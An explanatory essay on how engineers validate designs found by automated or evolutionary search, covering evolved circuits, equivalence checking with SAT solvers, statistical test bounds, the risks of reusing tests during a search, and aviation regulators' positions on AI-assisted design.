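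To catch narrow test conditions, engineers have to test several specimens across the operating envelope. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, report that evolved circuits do not normally work outside the conditions in which they evolved. The group, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also found that the usual tests for logic gates missed some failures:

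- An OR gate gave the right output for all four combinations of its two inputs, as long as they came in the order used during the search. In other orders, its output sometimes fell much too slowly. Covering the other changes took a sequence of seven input settings instead of four.
- A NAND gate worked when its inputs changed within microseconds but gave wrong answers when they changed over seconds.
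- An AND gate worked with a fixed load, but its output voltage deteriorated when it had to drive a copy of itself.

Engineers rarely specify that a logic gate must also work at low speeds, because conventional gates already do. Standard tests are short partly because conventional designs are predictable, so an unconventional design needs tests for properties that engineers normally take for granted.

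Expert inspection can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, and it may take only an afternoon. It is especially good at finding wrong objectives, since an expert knows many requirements that the score omits. However, an expert can overlook a fault in a design that looks normal, or reject a good design because it looks strange, as Krenn nearly did with the entanglement-swapping experiment.

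The table shows how these checks, and two more explained in the following sections, apply to four of the earlier cases. Entries marked "Done" describe checks that somebody carried out, and the other entries are predictions.

| Check | Tone detector | Radio | Solar panels | Tokamak controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld tests | Done: it handled other frequencies well | Longer sampling would show an unsteady frequency | Other dates would test the tilt but not the light leak | Other plasma shapes would not reveal the strain |
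| Second simulator | Done: simulation wrongly suggested that it could not work | Little help, since even a good oscillator failed in simulation | Would probably show the light leak but not the missing supports | Would help only if it calculated forces on the coils |
| Prototype | Already physical | Already physical | Floating panels would be impossible to build | Done: it controlled a real plasma |
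| Operating envelope | Done: heat and a new chip affected it | Switching off nearby computers would probably silence it | Wind and winter sun would test it further | Repeated runs might reveal wear but risk damage |
| Equivalence checking | Cannot represent its timing | Not a digital circuit | Not a digital circuit | Cannot represent the strain |
| Expert inspection | Done: the waveforms looked absurd, but the circuit worked | Done: an oscilloscope showed no stable oscillation | Done: found floating panels and slivers | Done: physicists recognised the strain |
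| Analysis of mechanism | Done: made sudden failures unlikely | Done: identified the aerial | A limit on available light exposes large errors | Could show whether control depends on the misused coils |

For the tokamak controller, the most realistic test gave the most misleading result, because nobody had included strain among the things to measure.

### Analysing an unfamiliar circuit

Engineers usually explain a machine by dividing it into parts and saying what each part does. Thompson and Layzell warn that an evolved circuit may not divide up this way, and that suitable methods can resemble neuroscience more than electronics. They recommend several, most of which they used on the tone detector:

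- Change the input, temperature or supply voltage, or replace part of the circuit, and measure what happens inside. Attaching a probe always alters the circuit slightly and may stop it working.
- Apply ordinary circuit theory. It may explain some parts even if the whole is too complicated.
- Simulate the circuit. If the simulation fails, the circuit probably depends on something the simulator leaves out.
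- Rebuild it from other components, which makes internal signals easier to reach and shows which properties of the original hardware matter.
- Measure its power consumption, which rises in most chips when internal voltages change. Removing the capacitors that smooth the supply makes brief activity visible.
- Use a tuned radio receiver to pick up emissions from rapidly changing signals.
- Examine the circuit's ancestors, since a mechanism may be easier to see before later generations refine it.
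- Compare it with other good circuits in the same population that work slightly differently.

These methods take a long time, and on the tone detector they left the timing mechanism unexplained. Thompson and Layzell argue that an incomplete analysis can still be useful if it limits what the circuit might do. An engineer may not need to know how a circuit keeps time, but does need to know whether it could suddenly change behaviour after running correctly for a day. The analysis largely ruled this out for the tone detector. No practical test during the search could have run long enough to do the same.

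A similar limit helps check the solar panel designs. No structure can collect more direct sunlight than falls on the box around it. With the formula for sunlight that Brenner and colleagues used, the limit for a cube-shaped box is about 2.6 times the energy of the flat panel, even if the panels absorb every ray. The south-facing cavity is below this limit at 2.30 times, but the early floating designs are far above it at about four times. Either some of their panels were outside the box, or the simulator was already counting some light more than once.

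The same calculation exposes a discrepancy in the paper. The method section describes a box half as high as it is wide, which would lower the ceiling to about 1.9 and make the cavity's result impossible. The instructions to the language model allowed a full cube, so the search probably used one. An engineer can calculate a ceiling like this without trusting the ray tracer or understanding the design, but this check would not catch an error of a few per cent.

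### Proving that two circuits match

For digital logic, a computer can often prove that a new circuit gives the same output as a trusted one for every possible input. Suppose a pump's alarm should sound when the pump is running (a) and is either too hot (b) or vibrating (c). The engineer's circuit uses three gates, and a search proposes one with two:

original = (a AND b) OR (a AND c)

new = a AND (b OR c)

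An equivalence checker connects both circuits to the same inputs and joins their outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. It then translates every gate into logical conditions. For an AND gate with inputs p and q and output r, these are:

(r is 0 or p is 1) and (r is 0 or q is 1) and (r is 1 or p is 0 or q is 0)

Together they allow r to be 1 when p and q are both 1, and force it to be 0 otherwise. The checker adds the condition that the XOR gate must output 1, then passes the list to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. If such values exist, they are an input on which the circuits disagree; otherwise, the circuits are equivalent.

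Here the solver would have to make one output 1 and the other 0. The original outputs 1 exactly when at least one of its AND gates does, which happens when a and at least one of b and c are 1. The new circuit outputs 1 under exactly the same condition, so no input can make the two outputs differ.

If the search had instead proposed a AND (b XOR c), the result would match the original on seven of the eight inputs, so a few random tests could easily miss the fault. The solver would find the remaining case, a = b = c = 1, in which the alarm does not sound because the running pump is both too hot and vibrating.

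Vasicek and Sekanina (2011), in *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware*, used a solver to check circuits during an evolutionary search. The search started from a correct circuit and tried to remove gates, and the solver rejected any change that altered the circuit's function. They timed the solver against a fast exhaustive test on parity circuits, which report whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. For circuits with 12 inputs, the exhaustive test took 0.04 milliseconds and the solver took 0.35. With 24 inputs, the exhaustive test took 139 milliseconds and the solver took 0.9.

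One of Vasicek and Sekanina's benchmark circuits has 45 inputs and about 1,400 gates. Testing every combination of inputs would take nearly ten hours per candidate at a billion combinations a second, while the solver took about 16 milliseconds on average. After 12 hours, the best runs on 11 such circuits had removed 17% to 58% of the gates left by a conventional design tool. Vasicek and Sekanina report an average reduction of 37.8%, but their figures for the individual circuits average about 33%.

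The method needs a correct circuit to compare against, so it suits improvements to existing designs better than new ones. Multipliers are also known to be especially hard to check, because the number of cases the solver has to consider can grow enormously with the number of inputs.

An equivalence checker would also miss the analogue faults that Stoica and colleagues found. Its conditions contain only ones and zeros and don't represent voltage, heat or the time a gate takes to switch, so it would pass both the slow OR gate and the AND gate that could not drive a copy of itself. It would also have found no difference between the tone detector's first frequency-sensitive ancestor and that circuit's predecessor, because their logic diagrams were identical.

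The checker also does not test whether the original circuit does the right job. A pump may still be dangerously hot just after it stops, and an alarm that works only while the pump is running would not go off then. The checker would pass a new alarm with the same fault, because the two circuits match.

### Accepting a proof before understanding it

Formal checking has recently let mathematicians accept a result that nobody could have read in full. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

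The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the formal statement was correct, the code compiled, it proved exactly this statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check in which a second, independently written checker accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

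Checking the formal statement was a form of validation, because no proof checker can decide whether a statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had examined the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement well before the proof appeared. A mistake in the new work was therefore much less likely to change what counted as success without anyone noticing. Engineers could take the same precaution by having other people write the specification before the search begins.

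Torres points out that the checks do not explain why the proof works. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide, but it still relies on 13 steps that it does not prove. Mathematicians could accept the proof without such an explanation because the formal statement covers everything the theorem claims, whereas a bracket's written requirements almost never cover everything its users need.

### Whether to restrict the search

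Engineers could avoid much of this work by allowing only conventional designs, which they already know how to check. Gordon and Bentley explain that manufacturers guarantee a digital chip's behaviour over a range of conditions if a design follows the usual rules, so the design should also work on other chips of the same type. Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory took this approach by banning feedback loops from some evolved circuits. Without the loops, the circuits would behave the same on a chip as in the simulator, apart from a short delay.

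Critics of such restrictions point out that designers adopted many of them to make the work manageable for people. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, suggest that designers using conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution may find better ones among these. Thompson and Layzell add that conventional structures may be hard to improve through small random changes, so restricting evolution to them could make the search harder. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, also argue for dropping the restrictions, but they accept that this creates problems, including with simulation and with robustness to noise and faults.

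There is little evidence that unrestricted circuits perform better. The tone detector is very small, but nobody built a conventional circuit from the same cells for comparison. Vasicek and Sekanina made large savings while keeping every circuit fully digital. Gordon and Bentley describe how Miller and colleagues evolved two-bit and three-bit multipliers that were much more compact than traditional designs. The multipliers used types of gate that standard design methods handle poorly, but a computer could still check each multiplier on every input. Both results suggest that an evolved design can be unconventional and still be easy to check.

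There is better evidence that some restrictions help. Stoica and colleagues allowed inputs to connect only to the control terminals of transistors, which prevents a circuit from drawing much current from whatever drives it. This rule made evolved gates easier to connect to one another and cut the time to evolve them by almost a factor of ten.

With this rule and more thorough tests, the group evolved a new type of gate that acts as NAND at one supply voltage and NOR at another. They knew of no conventional design that did this. The gate worked in simulation from −20 to 200 °C, although the search had used only one temperature, and a manufactured chip behaved much as simulated. This is a single success, but it shows that a search limited by a well-chosen rule can still produce new designs.

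A search can produce designs that are easier to check even without limits on what it may build. Thompson's later circuit, evolved with a clock under varied conditions, came out fully digital although nothing required it to be. Gordon and Bentley describe another method, called mixtrinsic evolution, which tests some candidates in a simulator and others on hardware. A design that relies on an effect present in only one of the two will eventually do badly. The method's developers also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two, to look for physical effects the simulator misses.

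Unusual physical effects are less of a problem when a manufacturer adjusts and tests every unit separately. Gordon and Bentley report that evolution has tuned mobile phone filters to correct for small differences between components, so that manufacturers could use cheaper parts. Whitley and colleagues mention a similar method that corrected clock timing in finished chips. Settings that work on only one chip are acceptable if they stay with that chip, though they may still fail as it ages or warms up.

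For a product that has to work on thousands of nominally identical chips, the evidence supports restrictions that make behaviour predictable, such as requiring a clock or banning feedback loops, but not a ban on unfamiliar arrangements of ordinary gates, which a formal checker can often verify. To measure how much performance a restriction loses and how much reliability it gains, researchers could run the same search with and without it, using the same computing time, and test all the winning designs on new chips.

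### Building a safeguard around the circuit

An engineer who cannot fully explain a circuit may still limit the harm if it fails. Thompson and Layzell suggest surrounding a complex circuit with an error-recovery system that detects a failure and resets the circuit to a safe state. The recovery system can be simple enough to verify formally even if the circuit is not.

For example, a conventional timer could send a known tone to the tone detector once a minute and reload the circuit if the detector gave the wrong answer. Reloading would help if the circuit had entered a bad state, but not if the chip had overheated, because the chip would still be hot afterward. In that case, the engineer would need a backup detector or a safe way to stop. These tests would also miss any failure that began and ended between them.

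A recovery system could also evolve a replacement circuit, as in NASA's work on extreme temperatures. NASA Tech Briefs describes an AND gate, evolved at 27 °C, whose false output grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C. A new gate was then evolved for the higher temperature. *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) reports a similar recovery for a rectifier, a circuit that passes only half of each wave. The original failed at 280 °C, but a new search at that temperature found one that worked. The new circuit's error score was about 6,000, compared with 4,500 for the original at room temperature and an average of 100,000 for the random circuits at the start of the first search.

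The processor running the search stayed at room temperature, and Keymeulen and colleagues assumed it would never fail. On a hot planet, it might fail before the circuit it was supposed to repair. Kumar (2005), in *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers*, identifies this as the remaining problem with the approach and describes tests, from −180 to 120 °C, of converters that such a processor would use.

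Keymeulen and colleagues also suggest finding good circuits before launch and storing them for use at different temperatures. Engineers can then test every stored circuit thoroughly on Earth, whereas a circuit evolved during the mission would have passed only the tests on board. Gordon and Bentley report that Stoica and colleagues saw this lack of validation as a reason not to evolve critical spacecraft controls during a mission, and worked on less critical systems such as sensors instead.

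## How much testing is enough

A backup circuit might need a hundred tests before launch or a billion, depending on how rarely it is allowed to fail and whether the automated search that designed it has already used those tests. For the most critical parts of an aircraft, no practical number of tests is enough. Regulators therefore also ask for a record of how the design came about, but a design found by automated search often comes with no reasons to record.

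### One finished design

Suppose the search is over and the winner passes n new tests. If the design fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a design passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. With Thompson's half-second tones, those tests would take 25 minutes. A bound of one in a million would need three million tones, which would take about 17 days. A single failure among the n tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

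For equipment that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours of operation instead of number of tests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the best-known target, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours on a civil airliner. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one unit. Such a strict target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

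In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a laboratory testing one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait would be 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten.

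They also examined a popular shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test can reproduce that input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up much this way.

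Redundancy helps less when the redundant circuits share a weakness. Suppose an engineer evolves three circuits, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses, and takes a majority vote. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a million uses. If all three also share a weakness that appears once in 10,000 uses, perhaps because the same simulator scored them, the vote fails more than 30 times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at the level of reliability airliners need. Littlewood and Strigini add that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

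Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of what an observer should expect next. For someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and has watched it run for T hours without failure,

chance of running for another t hours without failure = T / (T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about one chance in a million of running another billion. Anyone who claims better odds must have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

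### Tests that the search has already used

The 3/n rule assumes that nobody chose the design for passing these particular tests, but a search does exactly that. Suppose 250,000 candidates, as many as Thompson's run tested, all fail 1% of the time, and each one faces 300 tests. About 5% of them, or about 12,000 candidates, will pass every test by luck. The search will pick one of these, and its perfect record will be almost no evidence of how often it fails.

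To allow for this, the engineer can ask how likely it is that any candidate with a failure rate of p or worse slips through. If each candidate gets its own n fresh tests, the chance is at most 250,000 × (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ ln(250,000 / 0.05) / n ≈ 15/n

Most searches reuse one fixed set of tests, which is worse, because the results then steer the search towards designs that suit those tests. The program still looks at only 250,000 designs, but which ones it looks at depends on the tests. The calculation therefore has to cover every design it might have reached. Thompson's circuits had 1,800 bits, so there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ of them:

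p ≈ ln(2¹⁸⁰⁰ / 0.05) / n ≈ 1,250/n

| Tests | Designs the bound must cover | 95% bound | Tests needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tests of one finished design | 1 | 3/n | 3,000 |
| Fresh tests for each of 250,000 candidates | 250,000 | 15/n | 15,400 per candidate |
| One fixed set, reused throughout | 2¹⁸⁰⁰ | 1,250/n | 1.25 million |

The last row is a worst case. It shows what a clean record guarantees, and the winning design may be far better. For example, one search scored chip-layout programs on the same five seeds throughout, and those programs were at most 3.3% slower on 100 seeds. But an engineer who has only the reused tests cannot tell whether her design is better than the worst case.

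The engineer gets far more from tests that she saves for the end. Giving every candidate 15,400 fresh tests would take nearly four billion tests, while testing only the finished design takes 3,000 for the same bound. She can also keep several finalists without weakening the bound much. If she gives each of ten finalists n fresh tests of its own and accepts any that passes them all, the bound rises from 3/n to 5.3/n. If the winner fails and she repairs it, the repaired version needs new tests, because the old ones have now influenced the design.

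All three bounds assume that:

- the tests are independent, and chance picks them from the conditions the design will meet in use, in the right proportions;
- the failure rate stays the same, so the design does not wear out or age;
- whoever or whatever judges the tests recognises every failure.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Testing Thompson's circuit with three million tones at one temperature would not have revealed that heat disrupted it. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, however large n is.

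Simulation makes it practical to run huge numbers of tests, but it also makes the third assumption more important. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after 20 years and accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that checks each answer are correct. If a simulator overestimates the strength of thin walls, even a billion tests won't reveal that the thin-walled bracket is too weak.

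Measurement can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that merely following a standard in such a case can miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that quantification will not always be practical. Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed limit, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

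### What aviation and space rules ask for

Aviation rules compensate for the missing hours of testing by requiring evidence of how engineers worked. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) outlines the system. A safety assessment first rates the effect of a part's failure in one of five classes, from catastrophic to no safety effect, and that class sets the part's design assurance level. Higher levels require more rigorous work under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, or DO-254, its counterpart for electronic hardware.

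The engineers start from what the aircraft must do and derive requirements for each system, then for each item within it. They have to show that every lower requirement follows from a higher one, then verify each item, each system and finally the whole aircraft. A reviewer could ask why each gate is in the pump-alarm circuit from the previous section and get an answer, but would not get one for the unconnected cells in Thompson's tone detector.

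This process does not produce a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Littlewood and Strigini caricature the approach of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then accepting other, insufficient evidence. Conventional software has the same problem. According to *Design for Validation*, the British authority certified the Airbus A320 although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

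NASA put the evolved ST5 antenna through flight qualification like any other spacecraft part. The antenna was an easy case because a chamber test covered its main requirements. The mission's main purpose, as Lohn and colleagues point out, was to try out new technologies. For both reasons, the antenna's approval is weak evidence about how a regulator would treat an evolved flight-control circuit on an airliner.

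### What regulators have said about AI in design

Most recent aviation proposals on AI deal with systems that will run during a flight or assist pilots and air traffic controllers. A program used on the ground to design an ordinary bracket raises the different question of whether the program needs approval as well as the bracket.

In a paper for a September conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that an AI tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. A company that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A tool that designs a bracket would probably be exempt if engineers loaded the bracket until it broke, but not if the company approved the bracket for flight based on the tool's own simulator.

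The exemption requires the output to be verified "fully and independently". Rerunning the tests that guided the search would not be independent verification, as the 1,250/n bound shows. If a part is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, testing cannot fully verify the output, so the exemption would depend on proof or analysis.

EASA is still preparing its more detailed rules. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal was to add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation during 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations in which no human user need be present (EASA, 2026). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence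 (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027.

Standards bodies are working on the same question. Slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, mention a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also mention an aviation standard on AI, planned for the end of 2026 and known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

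The FAA has said less about design tools. Its roadmap included plans for a policy statement telling companies to disclose any use of AI in their systems or documents and to discuss certification early. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's own employees and contractors. In *BWB and AI* (2026), the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions writes that no FAA rule or advisory circular covers AI-based aircraft design, and that a proposed update of the rules for large aeroplanes does not mention it. JDA used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise FAA policy, so its account of the law is not reliable without checking.

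### Whether existing qualification is enough

The FAA's roadmap includes the main argument of each side in this dispute. It states that companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance, "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It also notes that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design.

The argument for keeping the existing system is that it evaluates the finished product. A bracket bends by the same amount under a given load whoever designed it, and the 3/n bound doesn't depend on the designer either. People also make mistakes, and a part can break even if its designer can explain it fluently. If the part passes fresh tests across its full range of operating conditions, an extra rule about its origin would add cost without adding evidence about the part.

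This argument is strong when the list of requirements is complete, but such lists usually rely on engineers' habits to fill the gaps. Even without a requirement for sideways loads, an engineer would probably give a bracket some sideways strength, because brackets normally have it. A search removes that strength if doing so saves a gram. The evolved NAND gate that failed only with slow inputs passed the usual tests for the same reason.

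The opposing case is that much of the confidence in the existing system rests on evidence that an automated design may lack. Suppose a company runs a flight-control circuit for 10,000 hours, more than a year, without a failure. The bound on its failure rate is then 3 in 10,000 per hour, which is 300,000 times the limit of one in a billion. The remaining confidence has to come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini list what engineers traditionally use, including a well-understood theory, a simple design and small changes from an earlier product that worked. An unfamiliar layout found by a search may have none of these.

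A good record for the search program would not be enough either. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92%, assuming the next project resembles the earlier ones.

The FAA says that requirements cannot be traced through a neural network, because nobody can link its thousands of weights to what the aircraft must do. This concerns networks on board aircraft and does not directly cover a program-designed bracket or antenna. Engineers can often work out afterwards why such a part has its shape. They could also ask a language model to write the missing reasons, but the FAA warns that these models can produce spurious material, and a plausible reason written afterwards may have nothing to do with why the part works.

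The evidence for requiring traceable reasons also has a gap. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that, after decades of use, there was still little hard data on how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success. Aviation's safety record suggests that the whole system works, but it does not show how much the designers' explanations contribute.

The two positions conflict less once the required failure rate is known. For a part that may fail once in 1,000 uses, passing 3,000 representative tests is enough, and it hardly matters whether a human or an AI designed it. For a catastrophic failure that may occur once in a billion hours, tests alone cannot show that a design meets the requirement, so the existing rules are adequate only if there is another kind of evidence. A formal proof can provide it for a circuit's logic, and generous strength margins can provide it for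 many structural parts. Where neither is possible, regulators have good grounds to reject a design that nobody can explain, even if a human produced it.

### Whether checking keeps pace

Automated design is producing candidate designs faster. JetZero, an American company developing an aircraft whose wing and body form one shape, has tried AI agents that change a design, rebuild its geometry and send it for aerodynamic analysis. One engineer can set up dozens of configurations to run overnight. In an article that JDA reproduces, its chief executive, Tom O'Leary, speaks of "running a million conceptual designs" and of getting performance data in days instead of months.

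JetZero needs approval only for the aircraft it decides to build, not for all million candidates. If each candidate gets fresh tests, going from 250,000 candidates to a million raises the bound only slightly, from 15.4/n to 16.8/n. The burden of checking depends more on how many designs are finished and how unfamiliar each one is.

Making a part for a physical test can already take far longer than designing it, as it did with Goddard's evolved brackets. The delay is tolerable for one bracket, but a company that wanted a new design every hour would need many more workshops and test rigs.

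Certifying new aircraft types is also slow. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, the subcommittee's chair, Troy Nehls, said that no company yet had a type certificate for an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that manufacturers at the hearing worried about the lack of clear certification standards for novel designs. The delay shows how certification works for unfamiliar aircraft, but it does not show that automated design was the cause. The rules for AI itself are taking years too. In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify them.

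The FAA hopes that AI will eventually speed up the checking too. In its roadmap, it notes that a modern aircraft is too complex for one person to remember every detail, and suggests that a single AI system might one day read all the documents and find gaps between them. Evans reports in *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI Reviewing* that the FAA already uses AI for a more modest task, helping to evaluate requests for exemptions from its rules, and that companies increasingly use AI to write those requests.

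Using an AI model to review companies' applications saves time, but if it is similar to the models the companies used, both may overlook the same fault, much as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If each model misses 5% of faults, both will miss 1 in 400 if their misses are independent, but 1 in 20 if they miss the same ones. A regulator could measure the reviewing model's miss rate by planting known faults in sample applications. If the model found all of 300 planted faults, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1% on its miss rate, provided the planted faults resembled those that companies' models actually leave.
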